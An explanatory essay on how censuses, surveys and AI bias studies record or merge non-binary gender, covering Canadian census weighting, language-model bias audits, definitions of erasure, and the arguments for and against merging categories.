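
#### When the population figure exists

Canada has a population figure for non-binary people but did not use it to weight the long census form. Imbrogno (2024) explains why in *Including Non-Binary Gender in the Calibration Strategy*. Each household in the 25% sample initially represents about four households. Statistics Canada then adjusts these weights as little as possible to make the sample match known census totals for each local area.

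Suppose an area has 12 non-binary residents and only one is in the sample. To match the total, that person's household would need a weight of 12 instead of 4, and everything else about the household would count three times as much too. Such extreme weights make other estimates less stable, so the office matched only Men+ and Women+.

Imbrogno proposes matching the non-binary total for a whole province, where the numbers are larger. A province is too big for the office's software to adjust in one step, so the method divides the provincial total into artificial local totals that lead to the same weights. In 500 simulated samples based on data from British Columbia, this gave more precise estimates of how many non-binary people have a given characteristic, while averages for the group were about as precise as before. The method would therefore help more with estimating how many non-binary people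 rent than with estimating their average income. In 2024 Statistics Canada was still evaluating it for the 2026 census.

### A two-gender baseline for a language model

Missing population figures also affect AI research. In October 2026, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* used two genders for the fictional workers in stories by the language model OLMo 3, to match its baseline of US employment statistics. The researchers state that their method does not measure how models represent non-binary people.

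The two-category employment figures justify leaving out non-binary workers in only part of the study. The researchers wrote prompts for 15 occupations and gave them to four versions of the model, from before and after successive stages of later training. In half of the 19,200 stories, the model chose the worker's gender, and the researchers compared its choices with employment figures. In the other half, the prompt stated that the worker was male or female, and the researchers compared the tone and variety of the stories. That second comparison doesn't need employment figures, so it could have included non-binary workers.

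A program labelled each story male, female or "none", and the researchers left out "none" when they calculated the odds of a female character. They report that these odds were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of later training as before it, and 3.14 times as high after the last.

Odds of this kind can rise while female characters become rarer. Suppose a model writes 40 stories about women, 40 about men and 20 with no gender. After training, it writes 30, 10 and 60. The odds of a female rather than a male character have tripled, from 1 to 3, although the number of stories about women has fallen by a quarter. Nothing suggests that OLMo 3 changed in this way, but knowing the share of "none" at each stage would let readers rule it out.

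The "none" label does not measure non-binary characters either. The program gave it to 4.0% of the stories whose prompts had stated that the worker was male or female, and would probably also give it to a non-binary character referred to as "they".

### What the form should ask

A single gender question with three options can overcount non-binary people. Albaugh, Harell and colleagues (2021) compared two large Canadian election surveys, one that used such a question and one that asked about gender and transgender identity separately. The single question inflated the non-binary count because some transgender men and women chose the third option. The Canadian census counted 59,460 transgender men and women and 41,355 non-binary people aged 15 and over. If a quarter of the transgender men and women had chosen a third option on a single question, the non-binary count would have been 36% too high.

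Forms that list "non-binary" under sex cause another kind of confusion. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Non-binary sex in the 2021 Census* explains that the bureau did not ask about gender because the census regulations did not list it as a topic. Someone who chose "non-binary sex" might have been describing their body or their gender. The bureau's standard calls for three separate questions, on sex at birth, gender and variations of sex characteristics.

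In 2022, the US National Academies panel recommended asking people for their sex assigned at birth and then their current gender. The gender question lets people write in a different term but has no "non-binary" option. Asking both questions separates transgender people from non-binary people and preserves information on sex, but it requires transgender people to disclose their sex assigned at birth. In *Canada becomes first country to release census data*, Wells suggests letting people identify themselves as transgender without that disclosure.

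US federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of January 20, 2025 defines sex as an unchangeable biological classification, male or female. Government forms that ask for sex may list only those two answers and may not ask for gender identity. Agencies then removed gender identity questions from federal surveys, including the National Crime Victimization Survey. This goes further than merging categories, because no detailed file holds answers that could be recovered later. The US census and employment figures already used only male and female before the order.

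A UK government-commissioned review led by the sociologist Alice Sullivan, published in March 2025, argues for recording sex by default. Sex is closely related to many outcomes in health, crime and pay, and the review objects to questions that mix it with gender identity. Reclassifying a few people can also substantially change the figures for a small group. If a town records 500 men and 10 women convicted of an offence, moving five people from the male column to the female one lowers the men's figure by 1% but raises the women's by 50%. The review accepts separate questions on gender identity, so its position, unlike the US order's, is compatible with counting non-binary people.

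Canada's statistical office collects both sex at birth and gender, and uses gender by default. It still uses sex at birth for measures such as fertility rates, but Girard and Ménard argue that neither continuity with older data nor a biological link is enough on its own to justify doing so. They partly rely on evidence that people never answered the old sex question uniformly. Before 2021, some transgender respondents may have given the category they identified with, so the older figures were not purely a record of sex.

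For the May 2026 census, Statistics Canada moved the gender question ahead of the one on sex at birth and replaced "male" and "female" with "man" and "woman", or "boy" and "girl" for children. Its *2026 Census Content Fact Sheets* (2025) report that the need for more detailed data on transgender and non-binary people was among the gaps users mentioned most often. The first results are due in early 2027, according to CP24's *What you need to know about the 2026 census collection* (2026).

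## Does merging erase non-binary people?

Statistics Canada knows which people their census forms describe as non-binary, but it counts them under Men+ or Women+ in most tables. An annotator looking at a distant figure in a photograph doesn't know whether that person is non-binary. Critics could accuse both of erasure, so it matters what "erasure" means and what the labeler could have known.

### The charge

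Much of the criticism began with two-gender schemes. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a person in a picture. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary and 72.4% treated it as unchangeable. Keyes describes erasure as perpetuating the view that trans people, including non-binary people, do not exist as a population with needs.

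The software can spread this view through other people's decisions. In one of Keyes's examples, an architect uses it to control who enters the bathrooms of a new building. The software recognises only women and men, so the architect has little reason to plan a room for everyone, and a non-binary visitor may be unable to use any bathroom in the building. Researchers who use the software to infer the gender of social media users cannot study non-binary users, and they have an incentive to delete accounts it cannot clearly classify. Keyes found 12 papers on human-computer interaction that relied on such software, and none mentioned the limits of recognising only two genders.

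Rasmussen, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *The Nonbinary Fraction*, made a similar complaint about studies of gender in astronomy. The eight authors, all non-binary, objected that most of these studies guessed gender from first names, so a non-binary astronomer is either "misclassified into a binary gender" or discarded as impossible to categorise. Strauss and colleagues (2020) repeated the complaint for planetary science.

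A third class keeps people in the data without calling them women or men. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, however, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) call it counterproductive to treat non-binary genders as one "monolithic third category" beside male and female, and say that people perceive it as harmful. They cite their survey of 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI, all but two of them white. Such a survey can identify possible harms, but it cannot show how many non-binary people share the objection.

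Dev and colleagues define erasure as invalidating or obscuring non-binary identities, whether by accident or on purpose, so good intentions are no defence. They also propose that erasure in text is a cycle:

1. Language software learns from text that mostly describes women and men, and its output reflects society's neglect of non-binary people.
2. People treat the output as a source of truth.
3. Writers and other language models absorb it, then stereotype non-binary characters or leave them out.
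4. The resulting text makes the neglect worse, and the cycle continues.

Their measurements support the first step. They counted over 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and 4,500 of "xe" in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, and most uses of "xe" referred to an organisation called Xe. In GloVe, a method that represents each word by its position relative to others, the nearest neighbours of "he" included "his" and "man", while those of "xe" were fragments such as "gtx" and "py". They did not test whether readers and writers absorb these gaps, so the full cycle remains a hypothesis.

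A merged class could help sustain such a cycle. If a bias test averages results for non-binary people with those for a much larger group, developers may not notice that their model treats non-binary people badly, and they will have no reason to correct it.

In the workshop paper *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) argues more broadly that two-gender thinking has shaped the idea of bias itself. Calado argues that many tests reduce bias to a single score, which hides the difference between an insult, a stereotype and a lack of representation. Many methods for removing bias also treat fairness as symmetry between two terms. One such method adjusts a model's word representations until "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". But paired words are not always equivalent, since "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" is not.

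If Calado is right, adding a third label may change very little. Suppose a bias score is the masculine share of characters minus the feminine share. A model that writes about 10 men, 10 women and 80 characters in the third class scores zero, whoever those 80 are. The characters in the third class therefore cannot affect whether the model counts as fair.

Calado's paper does not develop this point. It concentrates on word representations, and it does not explicitly consider non-binary identities or recommend abandoning the binary. Researchers could also extend a bias score like Mousavian and colleagues' fairness score to compare more than two groups.

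### Harms that a two-gender audit would miss

How much a merger hides depends on how differently a system treats the merged groups. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) tested this with separate terms for several genders. They gave 16 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and calculated the probability each model assigned to seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term from some Indigenous North American cultures. For comparison, they did the same with 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen".

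No model ranked any ending above both "a man" and "a woman". This is weak evidence of erasure, because most people are women or men and a model that predicts likely wording should reflect that. The comparison with random nouns is stronger evidence, because the largest T5 model consistently gave all five other terms a lower probability than the median random noun. This suggests that it had not learned to connect them with people. Part of the gap may be due to the method, which scores a word by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces the model splits it into. An unusual word with many pieces can therefore score low even if the model has learned something about its meaning.

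Hafner and colleagues also tested 110 illness names after openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has". They compared each illness's probability with its probability when the opening said "a man" instead. In the largest model from each of the five families, "nonbinary" shifted the predictions toward mental rather than physical illnesses. "A woman" had a similar effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. Averaging women and non-binary people together would therefore have weakened the measured shift in those three models.

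Some of this association may reflect real differences, since Canadian surveys have found worse mental health among non-binary respondents. It could still do harm in medicine, where Hafner and colleagues fear that a model might attribute a patient's physical symptoms to mental illness. They did not test a medical system, and all 16 models are old by late 2026. But the study shows that a test limited to "man" and "woman" can miss an entire kind of bias, and a test that added only "person" as its third term would have missed it too.

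### Six components of erasure

Descriptions such as "obscuring an identity" are too vague to determine whether a particular label is erasure. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, propose a more precise definition for language technology. They illustrate its six components with an automatic news summary stating that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", although police officers had shot him.

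- The **target** is whoever or whatever may have been erased, here the role of the police.
- The **object of analysis** is the thing under examination, here the summary.
- The **background conditions** are harmful patterns that the object should not repeat, here the media's habit of playing down police violence.
- The **base knowledge** is the information that the object should reflect, here the original article.
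- The **alternative** is a version that repeats the harmful pattern less, here "police officers shot and killed him".
- The **de-emphasis** is whatever makes the target less prominent than in the alternative, here wording that hides who fired.

Erasure requires all six, so an omission alone is not enough. In another example, the summary of an article about thefts from foreign tourists in Edinburgh omitted everyone's nationality. Liu and colleagues saw a de-emphasis but could not identify a harmful pattern that it repeated, so they did not call it erasure.

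They wrote the definition for the outputs of language systems, including classification labels, and leave the annotation of training data to future work. Applying it to a coding scheme therefore extends it. The extension is small when a program assigns the labels, as in Dinan and colleagues' classifier, but larger when human annotators or a statistical office do.

Liu and colleagues' definition allows the better alternative to be one that the system could never produce. For example, a wider set of gender labels can be the better alternative even if a program has only two. By the same reasoning, researchers cannot excuse a merger by pointing out that their codebook had only three labels, since they chose the codebook.

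It would be unfair, though, to blame a coder for not recording something the evidence did not contain. For coding schemes, the original definition should therefore also require that the alternative be feasible, meaning that someone with the same evidence but a better set of labels could have assigned the better label.

### A silent text, a photograph and a stated gender

Suppose a coder labels three items "unspecified": the sentence "The doctor left", a photograph of a stranger, and the sentence "The doctor, who is non-binary, left". All three cases have the same possible target (a non-binary gender), object of analysis (the label), and background conditions (the long habit of treating everyone as a woman or a man), but they differ in the other components.

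| Item | Base knowledge | Feasible alternative | De-emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor left" | No information about gender | None | None |
| Photograph of a stranger | The person's appearance | A more exact label for appearance | None of a known gender identity |
| "The doctor, who is non-binary, left" | The doctor's stated gender | "Non-binary" | A vague label replaces a stated fact |

The doctor in the sentence that doesn't specify gender may well be non-binary, but the label leaves out nothing the sentence contained. If the writer knew the doctor's gender and deliberately omitted it, the sentence itself might be a case of erasure. Judging that would mean comparing the text with what the writer knew, and the coder's label would still be correct.

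The photograph is a harder case because people can disagree about its base knowledge. If the label only has to reflect what the camera recorded, there is a good defense of MIAP against the charge, since nobody can see a gender identity. But Liu and colleagues point out that what people expect depends on their needs and experiences. In their example, users of a general question-answering system trained only on English text may still expect it to answer questions about traditions described in other languages, and its limited training does not necessarily excuse its failure to do so.

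A critic could similarly argue that a dataset about people should reflect how they describe themselves, and that its creators should have asked them. Sony did ask participants in its image benchmark for their pronouns. This criticism is reasonable, but it applies to the choice to use photographs of strangers. An annotator labeling a stranger's photograph has no better answer about that person's identity than "unknown".

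The charge is strongest for the sentence that calls the doctor non-binary. The writer stated the doctor's gender and a coder could easily have recorded it, but the vague label hides it from anyone who uses only the coded data. Liu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which software tags a picture of women marching for the vote as "people", "walking" and "street". These tags are accurate but omit why the picture matters. Programs that look only for masculine and feminine words, and guidelines that put everything else under "neutral", make the same kind of error.

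Labelling the doctor "feminine" because the text also uses "she" would be worse, since the label would be false as well as incomplete. Liu and colleagues consider misgendering a form of erasure, both of the individual's gender and of trans and non-binary identities in general. Applying a wrong label can erase a fact as effectively as omitting it. Liu and colleagues also describe how British newspapers called the diver Tom Daley gay after he had said that he was still attracted to girls.

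One mislabelled sentence in a private file may harm nobody. The harm grows when researchers publish totals from the file, or when developers use it to train or test a system that affects many people.

### Testing the defences

Researchers and statistical offices defend merging on several grounds. Most of these justify merging categories in a published table, but not when coding the data, because that permanently removes the detail.

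| Defence | At coding | In a published table |
|---|---|---|
| Gender is not observable | Valid where nothing states it | No separate figure exists |
| There are too few people | Not valid | Valid for estimates that are too imprecise |
| There is no baseline | Not valid | Valid only for the comparison with the baseline |
| Publication could expose someone | Valid only if keeping the record is dangerous | Valid for small groups and detailed tables |
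| Older data have two categories | Not valid | Valid for an additional, comparable series |

#### Gender is not observable

This is the best argument for merging categories during coding, but it has to apply to everyone, as it does in MIAP. Researchers cannot reasonably label most people "woman" or "man" on sight and cite uncertainty only when someone asks about a non-binary label.

The argument also fails when a person's own description is available beside the picture. Keyes discusses a study of Twitter users that inferred gender from profile pictures and checked the results against the users' biographies. Of the 2,433 users who described themselves with words such as "girl" or "mother", the software recognised 82% as female. Of the 2,033 who used words such as "guy" or "father", it recognised 86% as male. The researchers had people's own words but used them only to test the software. Keyes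 suggests starting from the profiles instead, by looking for pronouns, hashtags and words such as "enby", an informal term for a non-binary person.

#### Too few people

This defence combines two claims that need different answers. The first is that a small number of errors is acceptable. If 0.5% of people are non-binary and a two-gender program is right about everyone else, it is 99.5% accurate but wrong about every non-binary person. Keyes argues that errors that fall mainly on one population are discrimination, especially when that population already faces such errors almost everywhere. This reply is strong when the program is used to decide something about people, such as who may enter a room.

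The other claim, that a small sample gives an imprecise estimate, is often true. Some astronomy papers put it badly, saying they left out non-binary people for lack of "statistical significance". That term describes a result, such as a difference between two groups, not whether a group is large enough to matter. Rasmussen and colleagues object that this wording uses a statistical test to decide who counts.

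Strauss and colleagues add that such statements are incorrect, because between 0.5% and 13% of space scientists identify as non-binary. The 13% figure comes from a feedback survey at a single conference in 2020. Two surveys of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center found 1.1% in 2018 and 0.5% in 2020, and a 2019 survey of planetary scientists found 1.1%. These figures show that non-binary scientists exist, but some studies may still have too few of them for a reliable comparison.

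A valid worry about precision does not justify merging categories during coding. A separate label for three people takes up almost no space, and another researcher may later combine those three with people from other studies. A rare category does need checking, since Devinney and colleagues found that theirs had filled up with mixed-gender groups, but this can be done by reading the few items in it, which takes little time.

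Researchers who merge a small group for publication must also decide which group to merge it with. Strauss and colleagues object to groupings such as "women and nonbinary people" because they imply that non-binary people are a kind of woman. Researchers can avoid that implication by leaving the group out of the comparison and stating its size in the text, provided the number does not identify anyone.

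#### No baseline

As the study of OLMo 3's stories illustrated, researchers cannot compare non-binary characters with employment statistics that record only two genders. They can still code these characters separately and include them in every other analysis.

The lack of a baseline also matters less when the aim is equal treatment. To test whether a model recommends the same salary for otherwise identical applicants, a researcher only has to change the applicant's gender. The salary gap should be zero, whatever share of the workforce is non-binary.

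#### Risk of exposure

Critics of merging accept part of this defence because it rests on the safety of the people whom merging hides. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that astronomy is a small field in which demographic details alone can identify someone. They consider it acceptable to report all non-binary identities as one class, but advise against merging them when collecting the data. They also want people to be able to skip the question, because even choosing "prefer not to say" may reveal too much.

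They accept merging non-binary identities with one another, which keeps the group visible. Canada's practice of dividing non-binary people between Men+ and Women+ hides the group, so it needs a stronger reason, such as a table so detailed that even the combined group would contain only a few people.

Labeling people as non-binary can also put them at risk when the text is already public. An article may mention that a local teacher is non-binary, but a dataset with a "non-binary" label lets anyone compile a list of such people in seconds. Respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues similarly worried that software that links mentions of the same person could reveal that someone is trans or non-binary. A research team can keep the labels in a private file and remove them from the public version of the dataset.

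In some places, even keeping a record of people's gender may be dangerous, for example if the authorities could seize it. It is safer there not to ask about gender or record it. This risk doesn't arise with invented characters or test sentences that researchers write themselves, because there is no real person to expose.

#### Comparability with older data

Researchers can merge detailed labels to continue an older series, but they cannot recover detail that was never recorded. This is a reason to code in detail and publish both the detailed and merged versions. Planetary scientists did something similar with their workforce survey, which had no non-binary option in 2011 but included one in 2019. According to Strauss and colleagues, a separate publication split the 2019 answers into those from students and those from other researchers so that readers could compare them with the 2011 answers.

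For text, researchers can reproduce the old figures exactly if every new label fits entirely within one old label. "Non-binary", "no information" and "mixed group" can go back into "unspecified". If the old scheme labelled people by pronoun, the coder must also record the pronoun, because a non-binary person referred to as "she" would previously have counted as feminine.

Merging is less simple in surveys because some people who answered "woman" in 2011 might have chosen "non-binary" if they had seen the option, and merging categories later cannot identify them. A survey can measure this effect by giving the old form to a random half of its respondents and the new form to the rest. Keeping the old form for everyone would keep results comparable across years, but it would also continue to record some non-binary people as women or men.

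### Objections to a separate label

A separate label can do harm if observers assign it by guesswork. Keyes argues that adding trans people to the training data would not make gender recognition inclusive, because being trans means that a person's own knowledge of their gender takes priority over what others assign. A system that defines people's gender without their consent therefore cannot meaningfully include trans people. This argument counts against labelling someone "non-binary" because of a haircut, but not against recording a gender that a text states or a person has reported.

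The argument does not apply to fictional characters, because they have no self-knowledge for a label to contradict. If an AI-written story describes its engineer as non-binary, a coder who records this does not misgender anyone. If the story never mentions the engineer's gender, "unspecified" is the correct label.

Even with reliable information, a "non-binary" class itself merges different identities. Genderfluid people do not identify with a single fixed gender, and agender people may not identify with gender at all. Dev and colleagues add that English-language categories cannot accurately describe identities such as the Muxes of Oaxaca or the Jogappas of Karnataka. Keyes asks how anyone could design a system that included every possible non-binary gender.

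Differences between identity terms can affect results. In the audit by Hafner and colleagues, the model Mixtral consistently rated "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" as less probable than the median random noun. The paper does not report this for "nonbinary" or "transgender". An average over all five terms would have hidden the difference.

A single-choice form also can't fully describe people who would choose more than one answer. At the 2020 space science conference, attendees could choose several options, and two-thirds of those who chose "nonbinary" also chose at least one other. With only one choice allowed, a non-binary woman would have had to leave out part of her description.

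Some critics go further and question categories themselves. Rasmussen and colleagues write that discrete categories reduce their members to "interchangeable data points", and Dev and colleagues doubt that language models should represent gender as a set of fixed units. But critics also need categories. Strauss and colleagues cite the percentage of scientists who are non-binary as evidence that they exist, and Rasmussen and colleagues want to keep quantitative methods while giving more weight to interviews and personal testimony.

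The most practical approach is to store more detail than a study will publish. A survey can let people choose several options and record their own words, and a text coder can copy the phrase that states the gender. Researchers can then combine the answers differently for different questions. Somebody still has to decide which answers belong together, but others can check that decision and change it.

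Giving people a separate category can also harm them. Hafner and colleagues recount how psychiatric manuals gave gender variance its own category by classifying it as a disorder. This made non-binary and transgender people visible to medicine, but it also stigmatised them and gave doctors power over their access to care. A separate label in a bias test has a more benign purpose, but it could still encourage stereotypes if researchers report differences without considering their causes.

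### Whether disclosure is enough

Many papers use two genders or a merged class and acknowledge this as a limitation. Rasmussen and colleagues call such disclaimers "empty gestures". Keyes is more hopeful, arguing that researchers who have to define gender and state the limits of their definition may reconsider it while writing. Keyes adds that reviewers can then challenge them.

The evidence so far gives some support to the pessimists. Nearly all the gender bias papers in Ghosh and Wilson's sample used only two genders, even though most of the two-gender papers they reviewed named this as a limitation. Strauss and colleagues report that several studies of diversity cited the 2019 astronomy paper, noted its recommendations and followed none of them. Neither observation shows what would have happened without disclosure, and a disclaimer may still prevent a reader from misusing a result.

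Whether a disclaimer is enough depends on where the limitation came from. If a photograph contains no information about gender identity, the annotator can only label it honestly and explain the label clearly. But if a text stated that someone was non-binary and the coder merged them into another category, the loss was avoidable, and a disclaimer does not make the published total informative about non-binary people.

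A useful note about the merger would state which label the scheme gives to a person described as non-binary, how many such people the coders found, and whether a file with the separate labels still exists. A general statement such as "We recognise that gender is not binary" gives readers no information about a particular dataset. A paper could report, for instance, that 12 of the 1,000 unspecified items referred to non-binary people and that the original labels are available on request. Another researcher could then undo the merger. If nobody recorded the number, a paper that says so at least lets readers know that the merger happened at coding.
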